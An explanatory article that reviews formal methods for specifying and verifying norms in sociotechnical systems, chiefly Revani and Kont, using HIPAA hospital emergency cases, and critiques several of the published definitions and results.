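# Nirav Ajmeri and Özgür Kafalı on Norms as Requirements for Sociotechnical Systems

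## Norms, software controls and who is accountable to whom

A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations as well as software and hardware. In a hospital, for example, physicians, patients and managers deal with one another partly through a records system, and whether a patient's information stays private depends on the people as much as on the program. Engineers commonly think about the people early in a project but then leave them out of the specification, the precise description of the design. Between 2016 and 2019, three computer scientists, Özgür Kafalı, Nirav Ajmeri and Munindar Singh, published three linked methods for including people in the specification in a form that a computer can check.

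In the autumn of 2016, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh published *Revani*, which sets out a way to check a privacy specification and revise it when it fails. Their next paper, *Kont* (February 2017), gives a method for comparing specifications by what they enable and prevent, and *Desen* (December 2019) adds ways of moving a rule between people and software. When *Revani* appeared, all three researchers worked at North Carolina State University, Singh as a professor, Kafalı as a postdoctoral researcher and Ajmeri as Singh's doctoral student. Kafalı, who had moved to the University of Kent by the time of *Desen*, is first author of each paper, and the ideas belong to the three jointly. Ajmeri is now Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bristol. On his web page, he describes his aim as designing "ethical socio-technical systems" and building software agents that help their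 users make decisions with societal norms and human values in mind.

### A hospital in a disaster

All three papers use versions of one case from HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The act limits what a hospital may do with a patient's protected health information (PHI), much of which is stored in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Ordinarily, a physician needs the patient's consent before discussing the case with the family. The patient can also ask for confidential communications, which the authors interpret as preventing the physician from consulting a colleague.

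When a disaster fills the emergency department, some patients are unconscious and cannot consent. The hospital is also short of physicians and calls in outsiders, who need their patients' records. Guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians include both expanding the staff and relaxing the privacy requirements.

Software can handle part of this. A records system can require consent in normal times and drop the requirement once the authorities declare an emergency. As Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge in Revani, modern access-control models already cope well with such exceptions. But access control can't stop an outside physician who has read a record from repeating its contents to others. The hospital can forbid such disclosure and hold the physician accountable afterwards.

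### Three kinds of norm

The authors write such a rule as a norm, n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). Subject and object are the two parties. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the norm then requires, allows or forbids. The letter n stands for one of three types, and Kafalı and colleagues give a hospital example of each in Desen:

- c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate) is a commitment. The physician owes it to the hospital to operate on patients if there is an emergency.
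- p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty) is a prohibition. The hospital forbids the physician to pass a patient's PHI to third parties. The antecedent "true" makes the norm unconditional.
- a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR ∨ operate) is an authorization. Once the patient has consented, the physician may open the record or operate (the sign ∨ means "or").

The parties are agents, meaning autonomous parties or programs acting for them, and they can break norms, so each norm needs a life cycle that records its current state. The physician's commitment to operate in an emergency starts out *conditional*, since there is no emergency yet. When an emergency occurs, the commitment becomes *detached*, and the physician now has to operate. The commitment is *satisfied* if she operates and *violated* if operating becomes impossible, usually because a deadline has passed. Desen pairs every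 event with its complement, so "operate" is paired with "did not operate within the time allowed", and the two can never both occur.

A conditional norm enters the fifth state, *expired*, when its antecedent can no longer come true. The authorization above depends on consent, which a patient brought in unconscious may never be able to give. If so, the authorization expires, and the physician cannot use it to access the record when she needs to. A specification fit for disasters must therefore include another norm that allows access without consent.

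A prohibition reverses a commitment's conditions for satisfaction and violation. The physician violates the prohibition as soon as she discloses the secret, and satisfies it only when it is settled that she never will. If she could disclose it at any time in her career, the norm stays open for a long time.

Of the norm types, authorization departs furthest from ordinary usage. In traditional deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, nobody can violate a permission. If a person may do something and doesn't, no one has done wrong. Kafalı and colleagues point out in Kont that their authorization is different because it binds the party that grants it. If the patient has consented and the hospital's system still locks the physician out, the hospital has violated the authorization and is accountable to the physician. Accountability for an authorization therefore lies with its object,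 here the hospital, rather than with its subject, the physician, as it would for a commitment or prohibition. Kont describes the duty as in effect a prohibition on the authorizing party and Desen describes it as a commitment, but in both that party must ensure that nothing blocks the authorized party.

Checking whether someone could have acted is harder than checking whether she did. When Kafalı and colleagues translate an authorization into code for automatic checking, they mark it satisfied once its consequent happens. This test is cruder than the definition, because a physician may be free to open a record but never do so.

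The idea of a norm as a directed relationship comes from earlier work. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) developed it for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project in which laboratories share buoys, underwater vehicles and data that no single body owns. His norms have the same four parts plus a fifth, the organisation in which the norm arises. They come in five types, and the extra two are sanctions and powers. A power is the ability to change other people's norms, as when an administrator admits a member.

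Singh defines authorization slightly differently from the three later papers. He gives the example of an owner who authorizes a colleague to use an instrument between seven and nine in the evening. Bringing about the consequent while the antecedent is false counts as a violation, so a colleague who uses the instrument at ten is at fault. In the later papers, the grantor is at fault when an authorization is violated. A designer using those methods must therefore add a separate prohibition or a software control to catch a physician who opens a record without consent.

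### Making a breach impossible, or making someone answer for it

Revani and Desen call such a control a mechanism and write it as m(enabler, add, delete). The enabler is the condition under which the mechanism works, add lists the facts that become true when someone uses it, and delete lists the facts that stop being true. Logging in is m(password, {logged_in}, {}), which means that someone with the password can add the fact "logged_in" and nothing is removed. Logging out is m(logged_in, {}, {logged_in}). If s is the set of facts currently true, using an enabled mechanism leads to the new state (s ∪ add) \ delete, that is, the old facts plus the added ones minus the deleted ones. Nobody has to use an enabled mechanism. Kont has a simpler notation, which lists each agent's capabilities instead of mechanisms and has no expired state for norms.

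A physician cannot log in without the password, whatever they intend. Kafalı and colleagues call this kind of control regimentation, which makes a breach technically impossible. Its opposite, regulation, leaves the breach possible and establishes who is accountable to whom if it happens. Both terms come from Jones and Sergot's 1993 work.

A designer who regiments everything that can be regimented will also stop people who have good reasons to break a rule. Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues, in *Protos* (2014), use the case of a car insurer that wants to approve any replacement part costing more than $500. Software could disable such orders until it has a recorded approval, but then a mechanic with an urgent job has to wait if the approver is on holiday. If the mechanic instead *commits* to getting approval first, she can still order the part without it and take the risk that the insurer refuses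 to pay. In the hospital, Kafalı and colleagues observe, a short session timeout either interrupts a physician's work or drives her to a workaround such as storing the password in the browser, where somebody can steal it. Strict regimentation can therefore weaken privacy as well as delay work. The case for regulation is weaker where a single breach does harm that no later accounting can undo, and publishing a medical record comes close to that.

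### What norms add to the requirements formula

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a compact statement of what a requirements engineer has to show:

A, M ⊢ R

Here A is a set of assumptions about the world, such as that nobody can log in during a power failure. M is the specification of the software, R is what the stakeholders want to be true of the system's behaviour, and the sign ⊢ means "entail". If the world is as assumed and the software does as specified, the requirements hold. A rule that physicians keep quiet about what they have read has nowhere to go in this formula except among the assumptions, alongside the power failures. Kafalı and colleagues give it a place of its own, N for norms:

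A, M, N ⊢ R

If the assumptions hold, the software implements its mechanisms and the parties satisfy their norms, then the requirements hold.

Logically, this is a modest change. "Physicians do not disclose PHI" supports the same conclusions whether it is an assumption in A or a norm in N, and the new formula is no evidence that physicians will comply. But a designer can do more with a norm. No one is responsible for keeping an assumption true, and if it turns out to be false, the argument fails. A norm specifies who must comply and who can complain about a violation. The designer can strengthen it, weaken it or replace it with a mechanism, and can also check which requirements would fail if it were violated.

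Chopra and colleagues, including Singh, took the first step in this direction with Protos. They replaced the software specification with a set of commitments, S, and added a formal assumption, E, that participants satisfy them, which gives A, E, S ⊢ R. E is included because a requirement depends on commitments being kept, not just made; it does not mean that everyone who joins will comply. Protos covers only commitments, and Kafalı and colleagues object in Revani that it neither formalises mechanisms nor supports verification. They add both, along with authorizations and prohibitions.

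### Checking every possible future

To verify anything, the requirements must be as exact as the norms. Revani and Desen state them in computation tree logic (CTL), a language for talking about a system whose future can go several ways. The picture behind it is a tree. The root is the starting state, each branch is one course that events could take, and the operators pick out points on the branches:

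- AG p means that p holds at every point on every branch.
- AF p means that on every branch p holds sooner or later.
- EF p means that there is at least one branch on which p holds sooner or later.

One of Revani's requirements is that physicians close their sessions after reading a record. In CTL this is AG(EHR → AF ¬logged_in), which means that whenever a physician opens the record, on any branch, she is eventually logged out on every branch that follows. The formula sets no deadline, so a physician who logs out a week later satisfies it without serving its purpose. EF is weaker still. The requirement that physicians can access a record is EF EHR, which holds if a physician opens the record on a single branch, even if she is locked out on all the others.

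A model checker is a program that tests such formulas. Revani and Desen use an existing one, NuSMV. The designer gives it a finite model, made up of variables and rules for how they may change, and it explores the behaviours the model allows. If a formula fails, it can return a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement.

Kafalı and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree for the logout requirement. After the physician logs in, there are four branches. On the first she logs out without opening a record, which is harmless. On the next two she opens the record and later logs out. On the last she opens the record, does other things and never logs out, so the requirement fails. If the designer adds a commitment to log out after reading and restricts the checker to futures in which people keep their norms, the last branch is excluded and the requirement holds. Putting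 the branch back shows what happens when the physician forgets to log out. Both results apply only to the model, so the checker can't find a leak through photographing the screen unless the model includes a proposition for it.

### Sanctions, which all three methods leave out

In Desen, *violated* is a terminal state. The model can show that the physician broke the prohibition and that she is accountable to the hospital, but not what the hospital then does. The hospital's response would be a sanction, which *Classifying Sanctions and Designing a Conceptual Sanctioning Process for Socio-Technical Systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines as a positive or negative reaction to someone violating or complying with an expectation. Ajmeri and Singh are among the paper's co-authors, and it argues that norms are inadequate for governing a sociotechnical system without a full account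 of sanctions. Revani, from the same year, mentions that sanctions can be applied but does not model them. Kont and Desen leave them to future work.

The gap matters for the hospital case because the emergency rule in HIPAA is itself a rule about sanctions. In Desen, the emergency waives the HIPAA rules and so authorizes physicians to speak to the family. But the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its bulletin *HIPAA Privacy in Emergency Situations* (2014), says that the privacy protections "are not set aside during an emergency". Once the president has declared a disaster and the health secretary has declared a public health emergency, the secretary may waive the "sanctions and penalties" against a hospital that fails to comply with five provisions HHS lists. These include the requirement to get a patient's agreement before staff talk to relatives and the right to confidential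 communications. The waiver applies only in the declared area and period, and only to hospitals that have put a disaster protocol into effect. HHS (2025) repeated these limits in a recent waiver. Desen's notation has no sanctions, so it has to express the waiver as a change in what physicians may do.

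## Checking a privacy specification and revising it: Revani

In Revani, Kafalı and colleagues ask how to change what the hospital's physicians may do in a disaster without giving up patients' privacy. The designer supplies a specification, which lists the roles, possible events and actions, assumptions, mechanisms and norms. The designer also supplies the stakeholders' requirements, each as a CTL formula. The model checker then tests whether the specification meets each requirement. If any requirement fails, a revision tool suggests changes to the specification, and the cycle repeats until every requirement holds.

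### Four requirements and what they leave open

The hospital example has four requirements:

- **R-Disclose**, AG(¬PHI_disclosed): nobody discloses the patient's PHI at any point on any branch.
- **R-Access**, EF EHR: on at least one branch, a physician opens the record.
- **R-Logout**, AG(EHR → AF ¬logged_in): whenever a physician opens the record, every branch from there reaches a point where she is no longer logged in.
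- **R-Share**, AG(disaster → EF PHI_shared): from any point at which there is a declared disaster, at least one branch leads to a physician sharing PHI with the family.

R-Share is meant to ensure that physicians are allowed to talk to relatives during a disaster. Checking for a possible future in which they do so suits a permission, since a physician who may speak can also stay silent. But the test is weak because, as with R-Access, a single branch is enough to satisfy it, and a model with no disasters passes automatically.

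R-Logout has a different loophole. One of Revani's sample assumptions is that nobody can be logged in during a power failure, so either a power failure or a physician logging out satisfies the formula.

### Checking with and without violations

The logout tree shows the two ways Revani can check a specification. The designer can include only behaviour that complies with the norms, to learn which norms are sufficient for a requirement, or also include violations, to learn which requirements depend on people complying. With the commitment to log out in place, R-Logout passes the first check but fails the second, because a single branch without a logout violates it.

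Whether the model admits violations affects the four requirements differently. No mechanism can stop a physician from talking, so R-Disclose fails as soon as violations are admitted. Admitting them can't make R-Access fail, because it adds branches without removing the one on which the physician opens the record. With R-Share, it can produce a misleading yes, because a physician who breaks a ban on sharing supplies the branch that the formula needs. So unless the checker considers only compliant behaviour, a yes for R-Share doesn't show that sharing is permitted.

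### When one norm is stronger than another

To revise norms systematically, the tool needs to know which of two norms demands, allows or forbids more. Kafalı and colleagues define an ordering, written ≫, for norms of the same type with the same subject and object. Their examples are:

- a(physician, hospital, consent ∨ emergency, EHR ∨ ask_parents) ≫ a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR)
- c(physician, hospital, true, operation ∧ clinic) ≫ c(physician, hospital, emergency, operation)
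- p(physician, hospital, true, PHI_shared ∨ PHI_disclosed) ≫ p(physician, hospital, ¬epidemic, PHI_disclosed)

In every case, the weaker norm's antecedent must entail the stronger norm's, so that the stronger norm is in force whenever the weaker one is, and perhaps at other times too.

The condition on consequents depends on the type of norm. For a commitment, the stronger norm's consequent must entail the weaker norm's. For example, a physician's commitment to operate and do clinic duty requires more of her than a commitment only to operate. For prohibitions and authorizations, the weaker norm's consequent must entail the stronger norm's, because a more general consequent forbids or allows more. A ban on "sharing or disclosing" covers more acts than a ban on disclosing alone, and permission to "read the record or ask the parents" covers more acts than permission to read the record.

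Many pairs are not comparable. A commitment to operate at all times is neither stronger nor weaker than a commitment to both operate and do clinic duty only in emergencies, because the first applies more widely and the second requires more when it applies.

The ordering of authorizations also depends on how one reads "or". If the physician can choose between the record and the parents, she has gained an option. But her authorization makes the hospital accountable for not blocking the consequent, and read literally, "EHR ∨ ask_parents" is not blocked when the hospital locks the record but leaves her free to ask the parents. The "stronger" authorization then guarantees her less access to the record than the weaker one does. Writing two separate authorizations would avoid the problem.

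### Patterns for relaxing and amending

Revani's design patterns use this ordering. Three of them relax the norms to allow more behaviour. *Expansion* replaces an authorization with a stronger one, so that a physician who may open a child's record may also talk to the parents. *Release of liability* weakens a commitment, for instance by dropping clinic duty but keeping the duty to operate. *Accessibility* weakens a prohibition, so that a physician who was barred from sharing PHI with colleagues and from publishing it online is now barred only from publishing it.

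The *enabler* pattern relaxes a mechanism by replacing its enabling condition with a more general one. For example, software that opens a record only with consent can be changed to open it in an emergency too. Expansion will often need this pattern alongside it. Once the hospital has authorized emergency access, it is accountable for providing it, and it would be in breach if the software still required consent from a patient who was unconscious.

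Relaxing a rule can allow new harm, and two amendment patterns address that. *Responsibility* strengthens an authorization and adds a commitment that takes effect when someone uses it. For example, if the hospital allows longer computer sessions, the physician commits to logging out when she finishes the task. *Limitation* weakens a prohibition and adds another, which may bind someone else. For example, the physician may now share PHI with a colleague, but the colleague must not publish it.

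The printed formula for limitation doesn't match this example. It replaces pᵢ with a weaker pⱼ and adds a prohibition whose antecedent is the consequent of pⱼ. That consequent is publishing online, which the physician is still forbidden to do, so the prohibition on the colleague would take effect only after the physician had published the record herself. For the example to work, the antecedent has to be sharing with the colleague, which the physician is now permitted to do. The corresponding formula for responsibility works because an authorization's consequent is the permitted act.

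### From one satisfied requirement to four

Kafalı and colleagues start their demonstration from a specification that reflects common practice in emergency medicine before the revision of the HIPAA privacy rule in 2003. It bans disclosure, so R-Disclose holds. It fails R-Share because it makes no allowance for disasters, R-Access because it authorizes access only with consent, and R-Logout because it has no norm about using the computers. The tool then finds this series of changes:

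1. Expansion replaces the authorization with a stronger one, which gives the physician another way to reach the record, through the emergency department's computer. This deals with R-Access.
2. Responsibility adds the commitment to log out after reading the record, which deals with R-Logout.
3. Accessibility replaces two prohibitions with a single weaker one, which covers only disclosure to outsiders. This makes room for R-Share, and R-Disclose still holds.

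In the starting verdicts, R-Access and R-Logout both fail, which is impossible on the single-rooted tree the article describes. If R-Access fails, nobody opens the record on any branch, so R-Logout holds by default because nothing triggers it. Both could fail in a model with several starting states, say one with a consenting patient and one without, since NuSMV accepts a formula only if it holds from all of them, but the article mentions no such set-up. If the tree has a single root, expansion creates the logout problem and the responsibility pattern repairs it, which fits the purpose of an amendment.

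### How much the tool guarantees

Kafalı and colleagues call the process sound but not complete. "Sound" means that any revision the tool suggests for a requirement produces a specification that satisfies that requirement. They give no proof of this, though a tool could enforce it by running the model checker on each candidate. The guarantee covers only the requirement being repaired, so a revision may break another requirement, and the designer has to recheck the rest. "Not complete" means that the tool may fail to find a revision that exists.

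Soundness also covers only the requirements that the stakeholders have written down. In ordinary times, a physician in this hospital needs consent before discussing a patient with the family, but none of the four requirements covers this. A revision that let physicians talk to relatives without consent at any time would therefore satisfy all four.

The published series is one of several that Revani can compute, and the tool cannot rank them. The article lists a measure of improvement, such as distance from an optimal specification, as important future work. This worked example is the only evidence for the tool. The article reports no running times, larger models or trials with designers. Kafalı and colleagues added a study with human participants and a simulation in Desen.

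### Privacy norms as constraints on information flow

Researchers had already used norms to formalise privacy law. According to the theory of contextual integrity, privacy is a right to appropriate flows of personal information, and what counts as appropriate depends on the setting. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) expressed parts of the theory in temporal logic. Their positive norms describe transmissions a policy allows, and their negative norms describe those it disallows.

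According to Datta, Blocki and colleagues in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a transmission must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. For example, a positive norm in HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, while a negative norm requires the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A hospital sending such notes to another clinic for treatment must therefore satisfy both norms.

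Kafalı and colleagues object that existing approaches, including this one, either focus on control components or treat norms as hard constraints. A hard constraint separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour but doesn't establish who is accountable to whom after a breach. This criticism is only partly fair to the line of research as a whole. Because access control cannot enforce every privacy rule, Datta and colleagues provide two audit algorithms. The first checks an incomplete log as far as the records allow and returns the part of the policy that is still undecided. The second recommends how widely and how often human auditors should inspect matters that software cannot judge, such as a physician's purpose or beliefs.

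Their work also covers far more law, since they formalised the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. One of its provisions has the same form as Revani's responsibility pattern. A hospital may disclose directory information about a patient in a coma without first offering a chance to opt out, but must offer that chance once it becomes practicable. They list assigning blame for a violation as one of the remaining challenges. Revani's directed norms help with this because each one identifies the accountable party.

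### Requirements that contradict one another

Revani assumes that the stakeholders' requirements are consistent. In the hospital example, this depends on the choice of propositions. R-Disclose rules out PHI_disclosed, while R-Share requires PHI_shared. If a designer used one proposition for both telling the family and telling outsiders, no specification could satisfy both requirements in a model where a disaster can happen. The tool would find no revision. Because its search is incomplete, the designer could not tell whether the requirements were impossible to satisfy together or the tool had missed a solution.

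Later work on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules checks for such contradictions directly. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses rules of the form "when trigger then response", with "unless" for exceptions. Its tool translates the rules into logic and tests whether any behaviour satisfies them together. Suppose one rule requires a robot that helps people dress to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after a request. Once someone makes a request, the robot cannot obey both rules unless an exception applies.

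The tool also finds redundant rules and compares the set with behaviour that stakeholders want or fear. A set is too restrictive if it excludes desirable behaviour and insufficient if it permits harmful behaviour. Revani's R-Access and R-Disclose make similar checks, but Feng and colleagues also identify the clauses that cause the problem. Teams including an ethicist, a lawyer and engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The analysis covered 62 issues. All of these stakeholders were co-authors, though none had helped to develop the method.

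In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) make this kind of check the third of five stages in developing an AI agent, between eliciting the rules and implementing them. They illustrate it with a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user has fallen and does not agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes. Suppose the user falls and refuses a call, and the alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must then call within three minutes of the fall, but it may not call until four minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, so the robot can wait for it to end and still call in time.

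Their other repair addresses a consent problem like the hospital's. A user who is unconscious on the floor cannot assent, so the original rule would stop the robot from calling for help when the user needs it most. The revised ban applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot now needs to be able to detect responsiveness.

Calinescu and colleagues divide the tools for these checks into those that compare rules in pairs and those that examine the whole set. The tool by Feng and colleagues is of the second kind, so it can catch a contradiction that arises only when three or more rules interact, but it detects only some of the conflicts that depend on circumstances.

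Neither paper's rules name an accountable party. A SLEEC rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, and it is understood to bind the AI agent. If the robot fails to call, the rule doesn't settle whether the robot's manufacturer or the care provider must answer to the user. A designer could make the care provider accountable by writing the duty as a Revani commitment from the provider to the user. But Revani's notation can't express the four-minute limit, and the time limits were what revealed the conflict with the smoke alarm.

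## Comparing sets of norms by what they enable and prevent: Kont

Revani can establish that a specification meets its requirements, but not which of two specifications is better. In Kont, Kafalı and colleagues compare specifications on liveness and safety, two terms from the study of concurrent programs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) explain that a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a program finishing, while a safety property requires that something bad never happens. A safety violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no later event can repair it. A liveness property can't be violated partway through a run, because every unfinished run could still reach the good outcome.

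No hospital can guarantee liveness or safety while its staff are free to break the rules, so Kafalı and colleagues add an exception to both. In Kont, liveness means that in every course of events, something good eventually gets done unless someone is accountable for an infraction. Safety means that nothing bad happens in any course of events without someone being accountable for it. For example, physicians can always reach patients' records, or else the network administrators are accountable for the downtime.

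The exception makes the terms usable for people, but it also lowers the standard. A hospital that leaks records every week counts as "safe" if someone is held to account for each leak. In *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), Alechina, Dastani and Logan had already defined a system as safe if an agent cannot reach a bad state without incurring a stated minimum of sanctions, so a designer can ask whether the deterrent is large enough. Kont has no such minimum, and it does not define how someone is held to account. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), norms affect what information an agent must store about its conduct, whether it is liable for a failure, and which sanctions and remedies are appropriate.

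### Designs for emergency surgery

Kafalı and colleagues picture each specification as a point on a plane, with liveness on one axis and safety on the other. Their starting point is a(physician, hospital, authenticate ∧ expert, operate), which authorizes expert physicians to operate once they have authenticated with the hospital's servers. This works in regular practice but keeps out the outside physicians whom the hospital needs in a disaster. The designer can move from there in several ways:

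- A *loss* lowers one dimension and leaves the other unchanged. Adding a(physician, hospital, true, disclose) lets physicians disclose PHI and helps nobody operate.
- A *gain* raises one dimension at no cost to the other. If authentication with a state-wide system is enough, experts from other hospitals can operate too.
- A *boost* raises both. A central registry of credentials replaces authentication, so any registered physician can operate, and a new prohibition bars physicians without credentials from the records.
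- A *tradeoff* raises one dimension at the expense of the other. Admitting international physicians makes more operations possible, but the hospital may struggle to hold them accountable.

A tradeoff connects two optimal specifications, meaning that neither can be improved on one dimension without harming the other. Kont does not determine which of the two the hospital should choose.

### What a specification enables in each mode

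A norm that works on an ordinary day may be useless in a disaster, so Kafalı and colleagues compare specifications within an operating mode. A mode is a set of capabilities, where cap(agent, expression) means that the agent can bring about the expression. In regular practice, patients can consent and physicians can authenticate. Patients cannot consent in the emergency mode, and physicians cannot authenticate in the server-failure mode.

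A specification N enables a proposition r in mode M if N contains an authorization a(x, y, ant, con) such that r entails con and at least one of these conditions holds:

- ant is "true", so the authorization is unconditional;
- M contains a capability to bring about ant;
- N itself enables ant in M.

Take a specification containing only a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR). In regular practice the patient can consent, so the specification enables access to the record. In an emergency nobody can supply the consent, and the same authorization enables nothing. (The printed definition requires the capability to belong to the authorized physician, but the worked examples also count the patient's.)

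Kafalı and colleagues' own version of this example goes wrong because they add a(patient, hospital, true, consent), which authorizes the patient to consent. They conclude that the record stays closed in an emergency, but under their definition an unconditional authorization enables its consequent in every mode, even if the patient is unconscious. The specification therefore enables consent and, through it, access to the record. To get the intended result, the definition would also have to require that the patient is able to consent.

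### As flexible, as live, as safe

The simplest comparison is by enablement. One specification is *as flexible as* another in a mode if it enables everything the other enables. Suppose one hospital's specification has only a(physician, hospital, true, EHR), while another's has a(physician, hospital, authenticate, EHR) and a(physician, patient, consent, operate). In regular practice, the second specification is more flexible because it enables both reading records and operating. During a server failure, neither is as flexible as the other because the first enables only reading records and the second enables only operating.

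The other two comparisons use the ordering of norm strength, which Kont shares with Revani. Kafalı and colleagues treat every specification as closed under strength, meaning that if it contains a norm, it also contains every weaker version of that norm. For instance, a specification that contains an authorization to open the record after authentication *or* in an emergency also contains the weaker authorization to open it after authentication.

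For liveness, the stakeholders list desired properties. Specification Nᵢ is *as live as* Nⱼ if it contains every commitment in Nⱼ whose consequent entails a desired property and whose antecedent Nⱼ enables, and if Nᵢ also enables those antecedents.

Suppose the desired property is that patients get their prescriptions. Both specifications authorize physicians to authenticate. In N₄, physicians commit to prescribing once they have authenticated, and in N₅ they commit unconditionally to prescribing and treating. The commitment in N₅ is stronger, so by closure N₅ also contains N₄'s commitment and is at least as live. N₄ does not contain the stronger commitment, so N₅ is more live.

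The definition of *as safe as* has the same form, but with prohibitions instead of commitments and undesired properties instead of desired ones. In Kafalı and colleagues' example, the undesired property is disclosure. N₆ prohibits physicians from disclosing PHI, and N₇ prohibits them from disclosing it or consulting a colleague about it. They conclude that N₇ is safer.

By their definition, though, the two are equally safe. A prohibition counts only if its consequent entails the undesired property, and "consult or disclose" does not entail "disclose". N₇ adds a ban on consulting, which matters only if the stakeholders list consulting as undesired too. This result is reasonable, since a hospital that sees no harm in consultations gains no safety by banning them.

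The definitions also fail to reproduce the moves in the surgery example. None of the designs in that example contains a commitment, so they all have the same liveness. The only prohibition applies to physicians without credentials. It never counts towards safety, because Kont's capabilities exclude negations and no authorization in the example enables "¬credentials". The designs do differ in flexibility, because they enable different things.

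### Consistency, closure and two patterns

In Kont, a specification is consistent if it never prohibits an agent from doing something that it also authorizes or commits the agent to do under the same conditions. This requirement brings much of the tension between liveness and safety into the formal comparison. A new prohibition cannot by itself make a specification less live, because liveness depends only on commitments and what the authorizations enable. The specification becomes less live when the prohibition conflicts with an existing norm and the designer has to remove that norm.

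Closure makes this condition too strict. Suppose a hospital authorizes its physicians to read records and prohibits them from disclosing PHI. Reading and disclosing together entails reading, so closure adds an authorization to do both. It also entails disclosing, so closure adds a prohibition on doing both. These two added norms make the specification inconsistent. Checking only single propositions would avoid this false alarm.

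A similar problem affects one of Kont's lemmas, according to which a specification that enables a proposition also enables whatever follows from it. An authorization to read the record enables "read and operate", because that entails reading. By the lemma, it would then also enable operating, which the hospital never authorized. The problem doesn't arise in the worked examples because they involve only single propositions.

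Kafalı and colleagues supply design patterns for building and improving a specification. Three of them create an authorization, a commitment or a prohibition from the stakeholders' requirements. *Progress* then adds a strictly stronger commitment, and *Fortify* adds a strictly stronger prohibition. For example, a designer might start with a commitment to operate in an emergency and use *Progress* to add a commitment to treat and operate in an emergency or when the patient consents.

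According to the abstract, the patterns are proved correct, but the article contains no proof. A short argument is enough for Progress. The pattern starts from a commitment with none stronger in the old specification, so the new commitment cannot already be there. The new commitment's consequent still entails the desired property, and the specification enables its antecedent, so the result is more live. Fortify guarantees only that the result is at least as safe, because the new prohibition may not prevent anything more that the stakeholders consider undesired, as with the ban on consulting. Neither formula checks that the added norm is consistent with the others.

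### The surgery experiment

Kafalı and colleagues also scored two specifications numerically, using the kind of metrics they had proposed in a two-page workshop paper, *Formal Understanding of Tradeoffs among Liveness and Safety Requirements*. They wrote the test in ECLiPSe, a constraint logic programming system whose solver searches for all solutions that satisfy a set of rules and numerical limits.

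*Kontes*, the program's documentation from the Multiagent Systems and Service-Oriented Computing Laboratory, describes the strict and relaxed specifications. The strict specification lets a physician operate only if she has authenticated at Hospital A, is an expert in the procedure and has the patient's consent. Outside regular practice, the relaxed specification accepts authentication at any hospital and does not require consent. A physician can establish her expertise by formally asserting it, which makes her accountable if the assertion is false.

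Each type of procedure has a set cost, and the solver lists the combinations of procedures whose costs fit within a total. Kafalı and colleagues then compute two scores:

- liveness = supported procedures / all procedures
- safety = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians / supported procedures)

A specification with no constraints supports 48 procedures. Since the article also calls these "alternatives" and the solver lists combinations, 48 may not be a count of different kinds of surgery. The scores are:

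| Mode | Strict: liveness | Relaxed: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 9/48 = 0.19 | 9/48 = 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 5/48 = 0.10 | 35/48 = 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0/48 = 0.00 | 10/48 = 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The article does not give the number of operations by outside physicians, but the emergency score implies that it was 30, since 1 − 30/35 = 0.14. That leaves five by the hospital's own physicians, the same number that the strict specification supports. The relaxed rules therefore appear to keep those five operations and add 30 more, and only the additions lower the safety score.

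The score counts every operation by an outside physician as unsafe, no matter how skilled the surgeon is, and does not count the harm to patients who go without surgery. It also differs from Kont's own definition of safety, which allows bad events if someone is accountable for them.

In a server failure, the strict specification supports no procedures. Its safety score is then 1 − 0/0, which is undefined, but the table gives it as 1.00. This convention is defensible because no outside physician operates, but it also gives a perfect safety score to any specification that supports no procedures.

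The strict specification's emergency score is also odd, because the specification requires consent, which the emergency mode rules out, yet it supports five procedures. In an emergency, relaxing the specification is a tradeoff, since the relaxed version's safety score is 0.86 lower than the strict one's, although Kafalı and colleagues present the relaxed version as a gain with no reduction in safety.

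The results show how relaxing the rules can raise one score and lower the other. Kafalı and colleagues write that the results corroborate their theory, but the experiment illustrates the ordering without validating it. The researchers generated the costs themselves, used no hospital data, and scored the rules by counting operations, whereas the formal definitions compare commitments and prohibitions.

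### When commitments conflict, and when stakeholders do

Kont assumes that the norms in a specification do not conflict. *Coco* (2016), by Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, deals with commitments that are usually compatible but sometimes conflict. In their example, Bob has committed to his employer to be at work during working hours. As Alice's guardian, he must also take her to the paediatrician within three hours if she falls ill. Alice falls ill at ten, and Bob is due at work at eleven.

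Coco resolves this with a dominance relation, a set of rules that determine which commitment takes priority and when. If the guardian's commitment dominates, Bob can miss work without violating his commitment to his employer. If he goes to work instead, he violates his commitment to Alice when the three hours run out.

The priorities can depend on the situation. If Bob's wife Amy is at home and free to take Alice, her commitment dominates his, and he has to go to work after all. The solver looks for a set of commitments in which every conflict has a dominant commitment. If the rules do not rank two conflicting commitments, it returns more than one answer, so the designer can see the gap. The designer still has to supply the priorities, and Coco covers only commitments, so it could not resolve a conflict between a physician's commitment to treat a patient and a prohibition on sharing the patient's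 information.

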